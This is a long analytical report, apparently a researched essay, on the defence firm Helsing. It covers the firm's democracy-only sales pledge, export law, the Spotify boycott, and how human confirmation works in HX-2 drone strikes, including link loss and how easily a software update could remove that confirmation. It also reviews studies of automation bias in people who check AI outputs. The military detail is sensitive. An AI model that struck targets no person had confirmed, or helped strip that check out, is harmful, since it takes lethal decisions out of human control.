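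So Helsing is right not to rely on the score alone. Its exception for Ukraine is also easy to defend. Ukraine is fighting off an invasion by Russia, which scores 2.03. Ukrainians have repeatedly shown that they want to choose their own government, and their defeat would bring Russian troops closer to several democracies.

But the last of those reasons doesn't depend on Ukraine being a democracy. If the effect on other democracies can justify a sale, it could also justify arming an authoritarian government, such as a Gulf monarchy that buys air defence against Iran. Alliance membership isn't a reliable test of democracy either, since Turkey belongs to NATO and scores 4.26, well below Ukraine. Reil has said the company's whole goal is "We want to make Europe safer", which explains its customer list better than the index does. But Helsing publicly promises to sell only to democracies, which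 is a different commitment from selling to whoever makes Europe safer.

### The known customers

Most of Helsing's known business is with countries that would count as democracies by almost any test. However, "customer" covers several kinds of relationship, and some of the evidence is limited.

| Country | Publicly known relationship | EIU score, 2025 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Buys the HX-2; Helsing software for its Eurofighter jets | 8.73 | Full democracy |
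| Ukraine | Uses the HF-1 and HX-2 in combat | 4.79 | Hybrid regime |
| United Kingdom | Helsing subsidiary; HX-2 tests | 8.34 | Full democracy |
| France | Helsing subsidiary; HX-2 tests | 8.05 | Full democracy |
| Estonia | Helsing subsidiary; Contrary Research lists it as a customer | 8.07 | Full democracy |
| Sweden | Work with the arms maker Saab, which owns part of Helsing | 9.35 | Full democracy |

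Germany and Ukraine are the clear examples of democracies that Helsing serves. According to a company profile on Defence IQ, its British, German and French businesses each serve their own country's "sovereign requirements". That suggests government work in all three countries, but the only project in the profile is the German Eurofighter. The HX-2 trials don't show that Britain or France has bought the drone.

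The evidence on Estonia is weaker, as Contrary Research names no contract there. It mentions Helsing's plan, announced in July 2024, to invest €70 million in Baltic defence projects over three years, but that is an investment by Helsing rather than a government purchase of weapons. In Sweden, the visible partner is Saab, a company that may in turn supply the Swedish state.

Helsing has so far focused on European members of NATO, according to Contrary Research. If it sells further afield, Australia would be an easy case, with a score of 8.85 on EIU's democracy index. The United States would be a harder case than most people in the industry would expect. Its score fell by 0.20 in 2025, to 7.65, and EIU gave the functioning of its government the lowest mark since the index began. EIU blames staff cuts and politically motivated firings in the civil service, among other things, and credits the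 courts with preventing a steeper fall. It would be surprised to see the country become a hybrid regime but says it will be "watching developments closely".

Any credible version of Helsing's pledge today would allow it to serve the United States. But a European company that promises its customers sovereignty should have considered what it would do if Europe's largest ally continued to become less democratic.

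### When a customer stops being a democracy

Helsing's ethics text mentions guidelines for "potential customer countries" but has no rule for existing customers. Reil's list of extra factors includes changes of government, which could apply when an existing customer places a new order. There is no public information on what would happen to a half-delivered order or to weapons already in storage.

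This could easily come up, because weapons often outlast governments. Thailand bought Gripen fighters from Saab in 2008, the year the EIU first classed it as a flawed democracy, and Saab had delivered them by 2013. The Thai army seized power in 2014, and the EIU classed Thailand as a hybrid regime until 2019, when it became a flawed democracy again. The air force kept the jets throughout. Helsing had no part in that sale, but any arms maker with a similar pledge would have faced the same problem.

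EIU's longer record gives some reason for caution about countries low on the scale. Since the index began, only seven countries that started as authoritarian regimes have become hybrid ones, while thirteen have gone from hybrid to authoritarian. In 2025, though, five of the seven countries that changed class moved up.

If a customer turned authoritarian, Helsing could stop deliveries or software updates, but each would help only partly. Stopping deliveries works for drones that destroy themselves on their first mission if the army is at war and using up its stock, but an army at peace could keep thousands in a warehouse. Conditions at the front change so fast that a drone without updates might soon lose much of its value against an enemy with good jammers. It would lose far less against protesters or a badly armed rebel group, the people a new dictatorship is most likely to attack.

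The third option would be to build in a way to disable the weapons remotely. This would be the most effective, but it would contradict Helsing's argument for European technology, which is that a democracy must not depend on someone else's permission to defend itself. A ministry that found a hidden off switch in its drones would have good reason to buy elsewhere, and an enemy that found it could use it to win a battle. Helsing therefore can't offer its customers full sovereignty and also promise the public that it can take the weapons back. Its main power is in choosing whom to sell to, so it should be stricter with countries whose democracy looks shaky than their current score suggests.

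### Weapons that other companies sell on

Helsing's software can also reach a country that the company would never accept as a customer, if a manufacturer exports an aircraft that uses it. The pledge covers the countries Helsing sells to but doesn't clearly cover its partners' customers.

The Eurofighter is the most obvious example. Helsing and Saab are working on an electronic warfare upgrade for Germany's Eurofighters that uses AI to help recognise and counter enemy radars. Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo build the jet and have sold it to Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Oman, which are all authoritarian regimes in the index. Turkey ordered it in 2025. There is no public evidence that any exported Eurofighter contains Helsing's software, and an upgrade for one air force doesn't automatically go to others. But if the upgrade works well, foreign operators will probably ask for it, and Helsing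 would then have to decide whether putting its software in a Saudi Eurofighter counts as a sale to Saudi Arabia.

The Gripen E, the newest version of Saab's fighter, raises the question in a milder form. Contrary Research reports that the partnership with Saab is meant to put Helsing's AI into that aircraft. Apart from Sweden, its buyers are Brazil (6.76), Thailand (6.59) and Colombia (6.04), all flawed democracies, although a lower score on one question could move Colombia into the hybrid class. Thailand used its older Gripens to bomb Cambodian positions during the border fighting of July 2025. Nothing suggests that those jets carried Helsing software, but their use shows how soon a fighter sold to a peaceful country can be used in a war unrelated to European security.

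Helsing has similar partnerships with companies other than Saab. It agreed in 2022 to integrate its AI into existing Rheinmetall weapons, according to the encyclopedia entry *Helsing (company)*, and it has worked with Airbus on an uncrewed companion for fighter jets. These companies sell to many more governments than Helsing would. A supplier can include a contract clause that forbids re-export without its consent, and governments routinely demand such clauses for the weapons they license. Helsing may have them, but it hasn't said so publicly. A sentence about re-export in its ethics text would close a large gap in the pledge.

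In 2025 Helsing bought Grob Aircraft, a Bavarian maker of training planes that had earlier supplied trainers to the air forces of Egypt (2.79) and Jordan (3.28). These sales should not count as breaches of the pledge, because Grob made them before Helsing owned it and the planes are unarmed. But air forces fly trainers for decades and need spare parts throughout, and Helsing does not appear to have said publicly whether Grob still supplies them. If it does, a Helsing subsidiary is serving authoritarian armed forces today, in a small way. If it has stopped, Helsing has given up revenue for its principle and could reasonably publicize that.

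There is no documented case of Helsing's own technology reaching a non-democracy other than Ukraine by any of these routes. That is less reassuring than it would be for a company with a long export record, because Helsing is only five years old and most of its software is still being integrated into other firms' aircraft.

### What the pledge adds to export law

Helsing would need government permission for most foreign sales even without its ethics commitments. The German constitution forbids anyone to make, transport or market weapons of war without the federal government's consent. The War Weapons Control Act, which implements this rule, gives companies no right to a licence and makes it a crime, punishable by prison, to do any of these things without one. The Foreign Trade and Payments Act covers other military goods, including software. Helsing's British and French subsidiaries need export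 licences from their own governments.

Being a democracy is not a criterion in Germany's arms export licensing. Guidelines last revised in 2019 allow exports in principle to EU and NATO members and a few countries treated as equivalent. The government should refuse exports of weapons of war to all other countries unless Germany has a special foreign or security policy interest in the sale. It must also consider human rights in the receiving country, the risk of fuelling a conflict and the chance that the weapons will end up elsewhere.

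In practice the exceptions are large. Egypt was the biggest recipient of German arms licences in 2021, mainly because of warships and air defence systems. In January 2024 Germany stopped opposing the sale of more Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia. A company that followed only the law could have applied to sell to either country with some chance of approval. Helsing's pledge rules out both, which is the clearest way it restricts the company more than the state does. The Gulf states are among the world's richest arms buyers, so the pledge probably costs Helsing substantial revenue.

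According to Recall's summary, Reil makes this point himself, saying that companies working on defence technology must go beyond "static export laws" and form a more detailed view. But the law is less static than that. In August 2025 the German government stopped approving exports of military equipment that Israel could use in Gaza, and it lifted the restriction in November. Israel's democracy score stayed the same throughout. The licensing system could respond to how a democracy was fighting, which a pledge based only on the form of government can't do.

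The law can also forbid what the pledge would allow. Taiwan fits Helsing's stated mission almost perfectly: it is a full democracy with a score of 8.78, slightly above Germany, and it faces a much larger authoritarian neighbour. But Germany doesn't recognise it as a state, and German governments have long been unwilling to arm it for fear of China's reaction. The German government would have to change its policy before Helsing could seriously put the case to an ethics workshop.

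Ukraine qualified as an exception under both systems. Because it belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, the government had to find a special interest in arming it, much as Helsing had to set the index aside. The government is more accountable for its decision than Helsing is. Ministers have to defend export decisions in parliament, the government publishes yearly figures, and prosecutors can charge a company that ignores a refusal. Helsing's founders could legally revise the pledge without telling anyone.

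### The Spotify boycott

The most public argument about Helsing's customers began when several musicians took their music off Spotify. They were responding to Helsing's €600 million funding round in June 2025, led by the investment firm of Daniel Ek, who was then Spotify's chief executive. The British band Massive Attack spoke of a "moral and ethical burden", saying that fans' money and musicians' work ended up paying for lethal technology. The American rock trio Xiu Xiu explained, "Spotify uses music money to invest in AI war drones."

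As the boycott spread, many people came to believe that Israel was using Helsing's drones in Gaza. *Behind the Spotify boycott*, an investigation by the European Broadcasting Union, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, traced how this happened. A separate campaign, No Music for Genocide, was asking musicians to withdraw their songs from the Israeli market, and more than 1,000 artists and labels joined it. Massive Attack announced in a single statement that it supported that campaign and was leaving Spotify. The band wrote that the two causes were separate, but many readers missed the distinction. Xiu Xiu then suggested in a later post, without evidence, that the investment in Helsing might be connected to Israel.

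In Spain, activists and some news outlets treated the claim as fact. Activists threw red paint at a shop belonging to FC Barcelona, which Spotify sponsors, and the newspaper *El Español* reported that they did so because of the club's link to a weapons company "used by Israel". In November, more than 160 Basque musicians and bands joined the boycott through the group Musicians with Palestine. They said they wanted to free their music from the war industry in general, but some news coverage explicitly connected Helsing with Israel.

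Helsing had already called the claims misinformation in September 2025. It said that Ukraine was the only war zone where its technology was in use and that other European countries had it as a deterrent. An employee who ran Spotify's official account for artists wrote that Spotify and Helsing were entirely separate companies and that Helsing was not involved in Gaza.

EBU Spotlight found nothing that directly linked Helsing to operations in Israel. The closest connection was that Saab, a Swedish company that owns a few per cent of Helsing, has some Israeli companies in its supply chain. That is far from evidence that the Israeli army flies Helsing drones. The check relied largely on the companies' own statements and the lack of contrary evidence, and it couldn't have uncovered a secret contract. But drones leave wreckage, and journalists and investigators have closely studied the remains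 of weapons in Gaza. People who accuse Helsing of supplying drones to Israel should have evidence, and they had none.

The correction doesn't answer the artists' main objection. Someone who doesn't want to help pay for weapons has no reason to change their mind on learning that the weapons are in Ukraine. The connection is less direct than "music money" suggests, since Ek's private firm, not Spotify, invested in Helsing. But Ek became a billionaire through Spotify, which depends on musicians, so it is reasonable for them to care what he does with his fortune.

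Reil has met this attitude before and rejects it. He has said that he could not understand why Google employees protested in 2018 against their company's work for the Pentagon. He argued that open societies have to protect themselves, and asked, "if the best Google engineers are not prepared to work on this, who is?" That is a good reply to someone who wants Ukraine to survive but thinks making weapons is beneath them. It won't persuade a pacifist, and it doesn't address the objection of a musician who accepts that Ukraine needs drones but would rather have governments pay for them through taxes than have a streaming billionaire profit from them.

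The boycott did little visible harm to Spotify, which reported in November 2025 that its paid subscribers had grown by 12% in a year. By then, Ek had announced he would step down as chief executive in January 2026 and stay on as executive chairman. Spotify said the decision had nothing to do with the controversy.

The episode led Helsing to issue a statement in September 2025 that is more specific than anything in its ethics text, because a single Helsing drone found in another war would prove it false. But the statement describes only where the technology was at the time and makes no promise about later customers. Israel scores higher than Ukraine on the Democracy Index, so it qualifies more easily under the pledge, and nothing Helsing has published would prevent a sale. Anyone seeking assurance that the false claim of 2025 won't come true would need the founders to rule out such a sale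 explicitly.

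## How an HX-2 strike works and where a person decides

What soldiers can decide during an HX-2 attack depends on the steps Helsing has built into it. Niklas Köhler, one of the company's three founders, described those steps at a press briefing, probably in November 2025. The German defence site hartpunkt reported on the briefing, and UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reprints that report in English.

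### One strike, step by step

In the earlier example of the tank at the edge of a wood, 60 kilometres from the launch site, the drone receives a report with the tank's coordinates and a short description. The operator gives the launch command, and the drone flies to the area and searches for the tank by itself. The operator then confirms that the object the drone has found is the one to attack, and the drone carries out the attack alone.

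Köhler's account is mostly about the software. Helsing has published little about what the operator sees or how to call off a flight, so the last two columns below are partly inferred from the order of the steps.

| Step | What the software does | What the operator does or sees | Can the operator still stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target report | Takes in coordinates and a description, such as "main battle tank in position" | Has the reconnaissance crew's report | Yes, by not launching |
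| Launch | Starts the flight | Gives the launch command | Yes, until the drone leaves its catapult or launch box |
| Flight | Steers to the target area | Can follow the flight while the link holds | Probably, by radio |
| Search | Looks for an object that fits the report | Sees what the drone has found | Yes, by withholding confirmation |
| Confirmation | Holds back the attack until an answer arrives | Confirms or refuses the target | Yes, by refusing or doing nothing |
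| Attack | Tracks the target and steers into it | Can watch while the link holds | Not publicly known |

The operator commits the drone at launch using information that is already getting old. The flight to the wood takes 42 minutes at a cruising speed of about 85 km/h, and a tank driving at 20 km/h could be 14 kilometres away by then. The confirmation is the only step that requires a person to compare the report with what is on the ground now, so most of the human control in an HX-2 strike depends on it.

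### How the drone finds its way and its target

Published descriptions only outline the HX-2's map-based navigation, but the general method is well established. The software estimates the drone's position from its speed and heading. It then picks out features in the camera image, such as road junctions and the corners of fields, and looks for the same pattern in that part of the map. A match corrects the error that has built up in the estimate since the last one. A single junction could match many places on the map, but an arrangement of hundreds of features normally matches only one.

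The method needs no radio signal, but the camera needs a clear view of the ground. When DW accompanied a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk, the soldiers had chosen the day for its weather, but the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew broke off the flight. Clouds may have blocked the camera's view, though DW doesn't say so.

Helsing reports better results from a European Defence Agency trial in Portugal in autumn 2026. A company representative told Rozouvan (2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*) that the organisers jammed satellite navigation completely, even at the target, and that the HX-2 still hit moving targets. This is evidence only about navigation, because jamming satellite signals need not affect the operator's data link. A drone could pass such a test with a person confirming every target.

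Once the drone reaches the area, automatic target recognition software takes over the search. According to Calibre Defence, it uses "context-related comparisons" as well as the camera picture, presumably meaning that it considers an object's surroundings. For example, a long green shape at the end of fresh track marks is more likely to be a tank than the same shape in a row of greenhouses. The software then identifies a possible target for the operator to look at.

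Journalists who heard Simon Brünjes, Helsing's sales chief, present the drone in July 2025 gave different accounts of how Ukraine would use this function. Fiorenza, in *Ukraine conflict*, reported that Ukraine would not use target recognition at all, to avoid hitting civilian places such as kindergartens. Calibre Defence and Ukrinform reported a narrower restriction, under which the software may find targets but may not decide to attack them.

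The crew near Pokrovsk worked under the narrower restriction. Fiorenza may have condensed what Brünjes said. But if Ukraine did rule out target recognition in July 2025, it reversed that decision within about eight months, since DW's pictures of the crew with the HX-2 date from March 2026.

### The confirmation near Pokrovsk

DW's July 2026 report is the best public account of the confirmation step from people who use the drone. The pilot and navigator sat in a shelter with laptops and monitors. The pilot, who commands the crew and goes by the call sign Black, said they normally fly towards a target that reconnaissance drone pilots have shown them. The HX-2 can also identify targets by itself. Once the pilot confirms the target the AI has selected, the drone flies on alone.

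DW's reporter did not see the confirmation, because the flight ended before the drone reached a target. The crew hit a truck on a later mission without the reporter and showed DW a video of it. The description of the confirmation therefore comes only from the soldiers, but they had little reason to invent it, and it matches Köhler's.

The two accounts differ on who selects the target. In Köhler's, people choose the tank before launch and the drone has to find it again, while in DW's, the AI selects a target and the pilot confirms it. The difference may only be in the wording, since a journalist could easily write "selected" for "found". If DW's wording is exact, though, the software performs target selection, which is one of the two critical functions.

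Both versions keep a human in the loop, but the pilot has less information in the second. With a reconnaissance report, the pilot can check the drone's find against what other people saw and judged independently. Without one, the pilot has the drone's picture and its software's label, and if the label is wrong, the pilot may have no other evidence of the error. This makes automation bias a greater danger.

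Black said the system can't recognise that a target is already destroyed, so the check is useful even when the label is right. A second camera would help with this check. The crew's video of the truck came from a reconnaissance drone, so at least sometimes another aircraft is watching the same place.

### The last three seconds

Köhler says that whether the drone hits depends on the last three seconds. It can correct earlier errors, but a mistake at the end makes it crash into the ground. The wind near the ground differs from the wind at 100, 200 or 300 metres, and the target may be moving. The software has to adjust for all this within milliseconds, which no human pilot can do.

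Helsing gives the drone's top speed in the final approach as 220 km/h. At that speed, it covers about 180 metres in three seconds.

Suppose a bus pulls up beside the tank at the start of those three seconds. If the operator takes a second and a half to notice the bus, understand the danger and press a button, the drone has already covered half the distance. It then has 90 metres left in which to receive the command and turn away. An operator watching for this might react in time, but one who is also looking after several other drones almost certainly would not.

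The link may be gone by then even if nobody is jamming it. The radio signals that drones typically use travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curvature limits their range. An antenna's radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 times the square root of its height in metres, which gives an antenna on a ten-metre mast a horizon of 13 kilometres. To stay in contact from 60 kilometres away, the drone needs a horizon of its own that covers the other 47, so it must fly at about 130 metres or higher. In a 45-degree dive at full speed, it drops below that height three seconds before impact.

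Hills and trees would break the connection sooner, while a relay aircraft could maintain it. Helsing has not published how the HX-2's link works, so this calculation is only a rough estimate. But at long range, an operator would probably have little chance of calling off the strike during the final dive, even if the drone were designed to allow it.

In late 2024, members of the German parliament asked about such a veto for the 4,000 earlier drones that Helsing was supplying with a Ukrainian partner, not for the HX-2. They wanted to know whether anyone could break off an attack once it had begun, and how the drone chose between several possible targets. In the Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025), the government declined to answer either question because the details would reveal Ukraine's military capabilities. This secrecy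 is reasonable, since an enemy who knew what makes a drone break off an attack could try to cause it, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether the veto exists.

Köhler has plans that could lengthen the period after confirmation. A tank crew that notices the HX-2 can fire smoke grenades, and a drone that loses sight of the tank will miss if the tank moves. He suggested that in future the drone could break off and attack again once the smoke has cleared.

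By then the tank's crew may have climbed out to surrender, or an ambulance may have arrived, but the operator confirmed the target before the smoke. A careful design would require the operator to confirm again, which needs a working link, but Köhler's account doesn't mention a second confirmation.

He also wants the software to find the weakest point of a tank's armour and choose its approach accordingly. This rightly worries people less, because the drone still attacks the tank the operator confirmed.

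### Different labels for one sequence

Helsing and journalists have described the human role in several ways. In Helsing's press release for the December 2024 launch, Gundbert Scherf promised "full human control and oversight". New Atlas' *Munitions carrying HX-2 "x-wing" AI strike drone* reported the company's narrower claim that a human always controls "critical decisions".

According to Meta-Defense (2025), a French defence site, the public documentation describes an operator "in or on the loop" for those decisions. *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026) reports that Helsing's staff at the security trade fair in Nuremberg spoke of a human in the loop.

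| Date | Where the label appears | Label | Would it allow an attack that nobody approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Helsing's press release | "Full human control and oversight" | No, if taken strictly |
| At the launch | New Atlas | Human controls "critical decisions" | Depends on which decisions count as critical |
| July 2025 | Calibre Defence | "Human-in-the-loop" | No |
| Probably November 2025 | UAS Vision, from hartpunkt | Operator on the loop | Yes, unless the operator stops it |
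| November 2025 | Meta-Defense | "In or on the loop" for critical decisions | Yes, under the "on" half |
| March 2026 | Barone | Human in the loop | No |

The sequence Köhler described has a human in the loop by the usual definition, because the drone does not strike the tank unless the operator acts. The hartpunkt report therefore gives the drone a label that implies less human control than the report's own description of the attack does.

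"On the loop" could innocently be a loose description of the flying alone, because the HX-2 flies itself under its operator's supervision, while most drone pilots in Ukraine steer by hand. But that can't explain the use of "in or on the loop" for critical decisions, which must include the decision to attack.

The looser wording matters because Helsing could remove the confirmation step and still describe the drone truthfully. If a customer's specification said "in or on the loop", it would allow a drone that attacks unless someone stops it. The inconsistency may come from marketing staff and journalists who don't distinguish the terms. Helsing could clear it up by publishing one sentence saying that the HX-2 attacks only targets a person has confirmed.

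An industry source told Rozouvan in October 2026 that the HX-2's users have "complete control" because the drone works without Starlink, the SpaceX satellite network that many other Ukrainian drones use. By "control," the source meant independence from SpaceX. An army can have this kind of control even over a drone that chooses its own targets.

### When the link breaks

If the link to the drone holds throughout the strike, the operator sees what the drone has found and can refuse the target. The remaining doubts are how carefully the operator checks the target and whether a late refusal would stop the strike.

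If the link breaks after the operator confirms, terminal guidance finishes the attack and nobody can call it off. This matters more the earlier the operator confirms, because the scene around the tank can then change more before the drone arrives. At cruising speed, a drone needs about 42 seconds to reach the tank from one kilometre away, and three and a half minutes from five kilometres. Helsing has not published how far from the target an operator may confirm, or whether a confirmation ever expires.

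The hardest case is a link that breaks before the operator has confirmed anything. Several descriptions suggest that the HX-2 would continue its mission. When Helsing unveiled the drone, it told Janes that the onboard AI made it "immune to electronic warfare". Rozouvan, in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*, took this to mean that the drone could still search for, identify and engage targets without its operator. New Atlas attributed a similar claim to Helsing, and Meta-Defense wrote that after a link failure the aircraft searches for the target, re-identifies it and strikes. In May 2026, Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* (2026) still described the drone as engaging targets even after losing contact with the operator.

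None of these descriptions makes clear whether a person has to confirm the target before the link fails. They would all fit a drone that loses sight of a confirmed tank behind some trees, finds it again and hits it, but also one that hits a target that no one confirmed.

Brünjes gave Ukrinform what is still the most specific answer. He said that the drone flies back to where it last had contact and that Ukraine's version does not strike by itself. If he is right, the HX-2 does not attack in the third case. But he was speaking in July 2025, about one customer, and only about what Helsing was doing "at this time".

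Since October 2025, Ukrainian forces have flown thousands of HX-2 missions, according to Rozouvan's industry source. Under heavy jamming, some of those drones must have lost their link before anyone confirmed a target. Helsing and the Ukrainian army very probably know what happened next, but neither has disclosed it publicly.

The German military has been no more specific about the drones it is buying. Its press text, which appears in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), says that loitering munitions can attack targets after a decision by the operator. It doesn't specify when the operator has to make that decision, so the decision could be the launch command.

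So public evidence doesn't establish what today's HX-2 does when the link fails before confirmation. Brünjes's answer makes it more likely than not that the Ukrainian version does not strike. There is no comparable statement about the versions for other customers.

### Re-identifying a target and choosing one

The word "re-identify" suggests that the drone finds only the tank that people have already chosen. If this works, the software does not select the target. Similarly, a crew that fires a cruise missile at a bridge chooses the bridge before launch.

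But a tank, unlike a bridge, can move. To re-identify one, the software has to establish that it is the same tank, and coordinates and a description don't help much with that. The software can use them to check that an object is a tank and is near the right place, but any other tank nearby would pass the same check. That tank could even belong to the drone's own side, since Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72.

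Whether the drone is re-identifying a target or choosing a new one therefore depends on how far it may search, how old the target report is and how many vehicles are in the area. Suppose the software may search within 100 metres of the reported position, the report is ten minutes old, and only one vehicle is there. Most people would accept that the drone has found the right tank. Now suppose it may search within five kilometres, an area of almost 80 square kilometres, and the report is an hour old. A drone with those settings is choosing a new target. Helsing has published neither a search radius nor an age limit for target reports.

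In September 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported on a test in which a Swedish drone selected and bombed a target by itself, using a map that a person had drawn. People limited what the drone could do but did not choose the particular target. An HX-2 that searched a large area without a link would be closer to this than to the sequence Köhler described, even if an operator had sent it after one particular tank.

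The confirmation adds a person looking at the place shortly before the explosion, who could see a school bus that arrived half an hour after the reconnaissance crew made its report. It is fair to argue that the launch command is approval enough when the report is recent and the target stands alone, because a person did choose a specific tank. Relying on the launch command alone would still give up that later look.

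### A limit in software

Calibre Defence reported, in an article that hartpunkt first published on 10 July 2025, that it would be technically "entirely feasible" to let the AI make the engagement decision without human confirmation. According to the article, Helsing leaves the decision to people for ethical reasons, in line with its own commitment and Western armed forces' demand for a human in the loop.

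Either of those reasons could end without the other. Western armies could stop asking for a human in the loop, which would leave only Helsing's own commitment, or Helsing could change its mind while its customers still insisted on having a human in the loop.

Removing the human confirmation would probably be a small change. The HX-2 can already fly to an area, find a tank and steer into it. The confirmation comes after the drone finds the tank and before it steers into it. Without that step, the software would send the target straight to the guidance system. The drone would need no new camera, engine or warhead, so a software update could in principle convert large numbers of stored drones.

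Helsing's *Softwaredefinierte Assurance* (2024), a white paper on how armed forces should check and approve military software, explains why the company wants quick updates. It argues that new versions should reach the battlefield without hardware changes, and that approval should become a continuous cycle of many releases instead of one examination that lasts for years. Each round could then focus on the conditions in which soldiers are about to use the weapon.

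This makes sense for a drone that has to cope with new jammers every couple of weeks. It also means that an inspector who checked the confirmation step in one version knows little about later versions, unless every round of approval includes that check.

Customers might also be able to change some settings. Barone describes a simulator for training HX-2 operators in which they can switch between several autonomy modes, from highly assisted to more manual control. This shows that how much the drone does by itself is partly adjustable. Helsing's representatives said that the authority to attack stays with the operator, and nothing in Barone's description suggests a mode that attacks without confirmation.

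Deeper changes would be difficult without Helsing's help. According to heise online's *Swarm formation*, Helsing says the software is encrypted and protected against reverse engineering. This is sensible for a weapon that the enemy may recover, and it also stops a buyer from removing or inspecting the confirmation step without Helsing's cooperation.

Paying for a drone doesn't guarantee access to its code either. Germany paid for the 4,000 earlier drones with public money, but the Bundesregierung stated in its answer about them that no German authority had taken part in programming the AI. The contract was between the company and Ukraine.

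A buyer with enough access could verify the limit, which should be easier to check than the rest of the software. Helsing's white paper acknowledges that many established checks are difficult or impossible to apply to AI, because developers build the models from data instead of writing the code by hand. That is a problem for target recognition, but the confirmation step doesn't have to use AI. It could be ordinary code that blocks the attack until a valid approval arrives, short enough for an inspector to read in an afternoon. A separate circuit that keeps the warhead from arming would be a stronger safeguard. Helsing has not said which method the HX-2 uses.

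The inspector would also have to know that the drones in the warehouse run the same code. The standard way for software engineers to check this is to compare a digital fingerprint of the approved version with one computed from the code on each machine. A buyer would need to repeat the comparison after every update.

A buyer without the source code can still test the drone by repeatedly cutting the link before the operator confirms the strike and recording whether the drone attacks. If it did not attack in any of 300 independent trials, the buyer could be 95% confident that it would attack in fewer than about 1% of such cases. This result would apply only to the software version, settings and conditions tested, and it could not rule out another mode that someone might switch on later.

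Simulation makes many more trials affordable. Köhler says Helsing used up an average of 30 drones a week for about two years, or roughly 3,000, partly to collect data for its simulator. An army that used that simulator to check the drone would be relying on Helsing to help evaluate its own product.

Helsing sensibly argues in its white paper that the armed forces should own and keep control of simulation environments, test data and definitions of operating conditions, even if companies help to build them. A ministry that followed this advice could test the confirmation step without relying on Helsing's claims about it.

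Germany's published tests have so far covered the part of the attack that follows the operator's decision, from the approach to the target to the effect of the warhead. In the week of 9 November 2026, the German military fired the HX-2 and a competing drone, Stark's Virtus, with live warheads, mainly at its test centre in Meppen. Both drones passed, but the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates, according to Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*.

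The full qualification is still under way and also examines how the drone's components work together. It may cover what happens when the link fails, but the military has published no results on this. CPM Defence Network adds that the contracts allow development, testing and preparation for service to overlap, so the software may keep changing while soldiers train with the drone.

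## The human role in Helsing's targeting software, air defence and combat aircraft

An operator who confirms an HX-2 strike has the most control when watching only one drone. Helsing also makes software that lets one person direct several drones, suggests targets from intelligence reports, shoots down missiles and flies combat aircraft. People have some role in all of these, but they often have more to check or less time to check it.

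Helsing concedes in its ethics text that a person's ability to scrutinise AI depends on workload, fatigue, screen design and how reliable the AI seems. Reliability has the least obvious effect, because reliable software can make people worse at checking it. As a hypothetical example, if target recognition software is right 99 times out of 100 and an operator checks ten targets a day, the operator would see a wrong label about once every ten days, usually after a long run of correct ones.

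### What experiments show about people who check AI

Automation bias can lead an operator to overlook an ambulance because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission), or to confirm a tractor as a target because the software labelled it a tank (an error of commission). People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw pictures of ten aircraft, with some details hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or enemy. After most answers, the cadets received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, some of which was wrong, and could then change their answer.

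The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets changed their answer after advice in 14% of cases and the civilians in 23%. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the AI more appropriately.

The gap is hard to interpret because changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong, and these percentages also include advice from the human analyst. In the practice rounds, the civilians were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, against 77% for the cadets. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers controlled for individual differences in their statistical tests, but they say they can't prove that military training made the cadets more careful.

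Everyone in the experiment gave an answer before seeing the advice, but an HX-2 operator sees the target the drone has found before deciding whether to confirm it. The operator may therefore never form an independent opinion. The cadets might have done worse if they had seen the advice first.

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks that suited their field. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Drone crews are closer to the experts, and they have a strong reason to avoid hitting their own side.

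Another experiment, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), examined how responsible people feel for a decision. In it, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Some could choose from six actions, while for others an AI had blocked all but four, two or one.

People with only one action available decided faster than everyone else and felt less responsible if the drone crashed. They also made better decisions, because the simulated AI had blocked only unsafe actions. But in the last round every action led to a crash, and the people with one option had almost always accepted the AI's proposal, rejecting it in only 22 of 700 decisions.

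Confirming or refusing an HX-2 target is a similar choice, except that refusing a strike leaves the target alone, whereas rejecting every action could not save the delivery drone. Soldiers may therefore refuse more readily. People with two actions to choose from felt about as responsible as people with six, so an extra button that tells the drone to circle and look again might help an operator take the decision more seriously.

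Helsing has not published a minimum decision time for any of the systems below.

| System | What the software does | What the person does, according to public descriptions | What limits the person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altra | Plans missions for groups of drones, finds targets and recommends attacks | Designates targets, can take control of a drone and keeps the authority to attack | The number of drones for each operator |
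| Clarity | Searches intelligence, nominates targets and prepares data for weapons | Reviews the evidence, selects each target and authorises each hand-off to a weapon | The number of targets it nominates |
| CONTRA | Tracks objects in the air and decides on interceptions | Exercises "human oversight", without further detail | The speed and number of the attackers |
| Centaur in the CA-1 Europa | Flies the aircraft and carries out the mission | Plans, controls and watches the mission | Whether the radio link works, and how fast the fight develops |

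### Altra and one operator with ten drones

Altra is Helsing's software for reconnaissance and strikes. It combines data from drones and other sensors, recognises possible targets and recommends which ones to attack. According to Barone, it can also coordinate artillery and mortars, so an operator who accepts one of its recommendations may be ordering shellfire instead of a drone strike.

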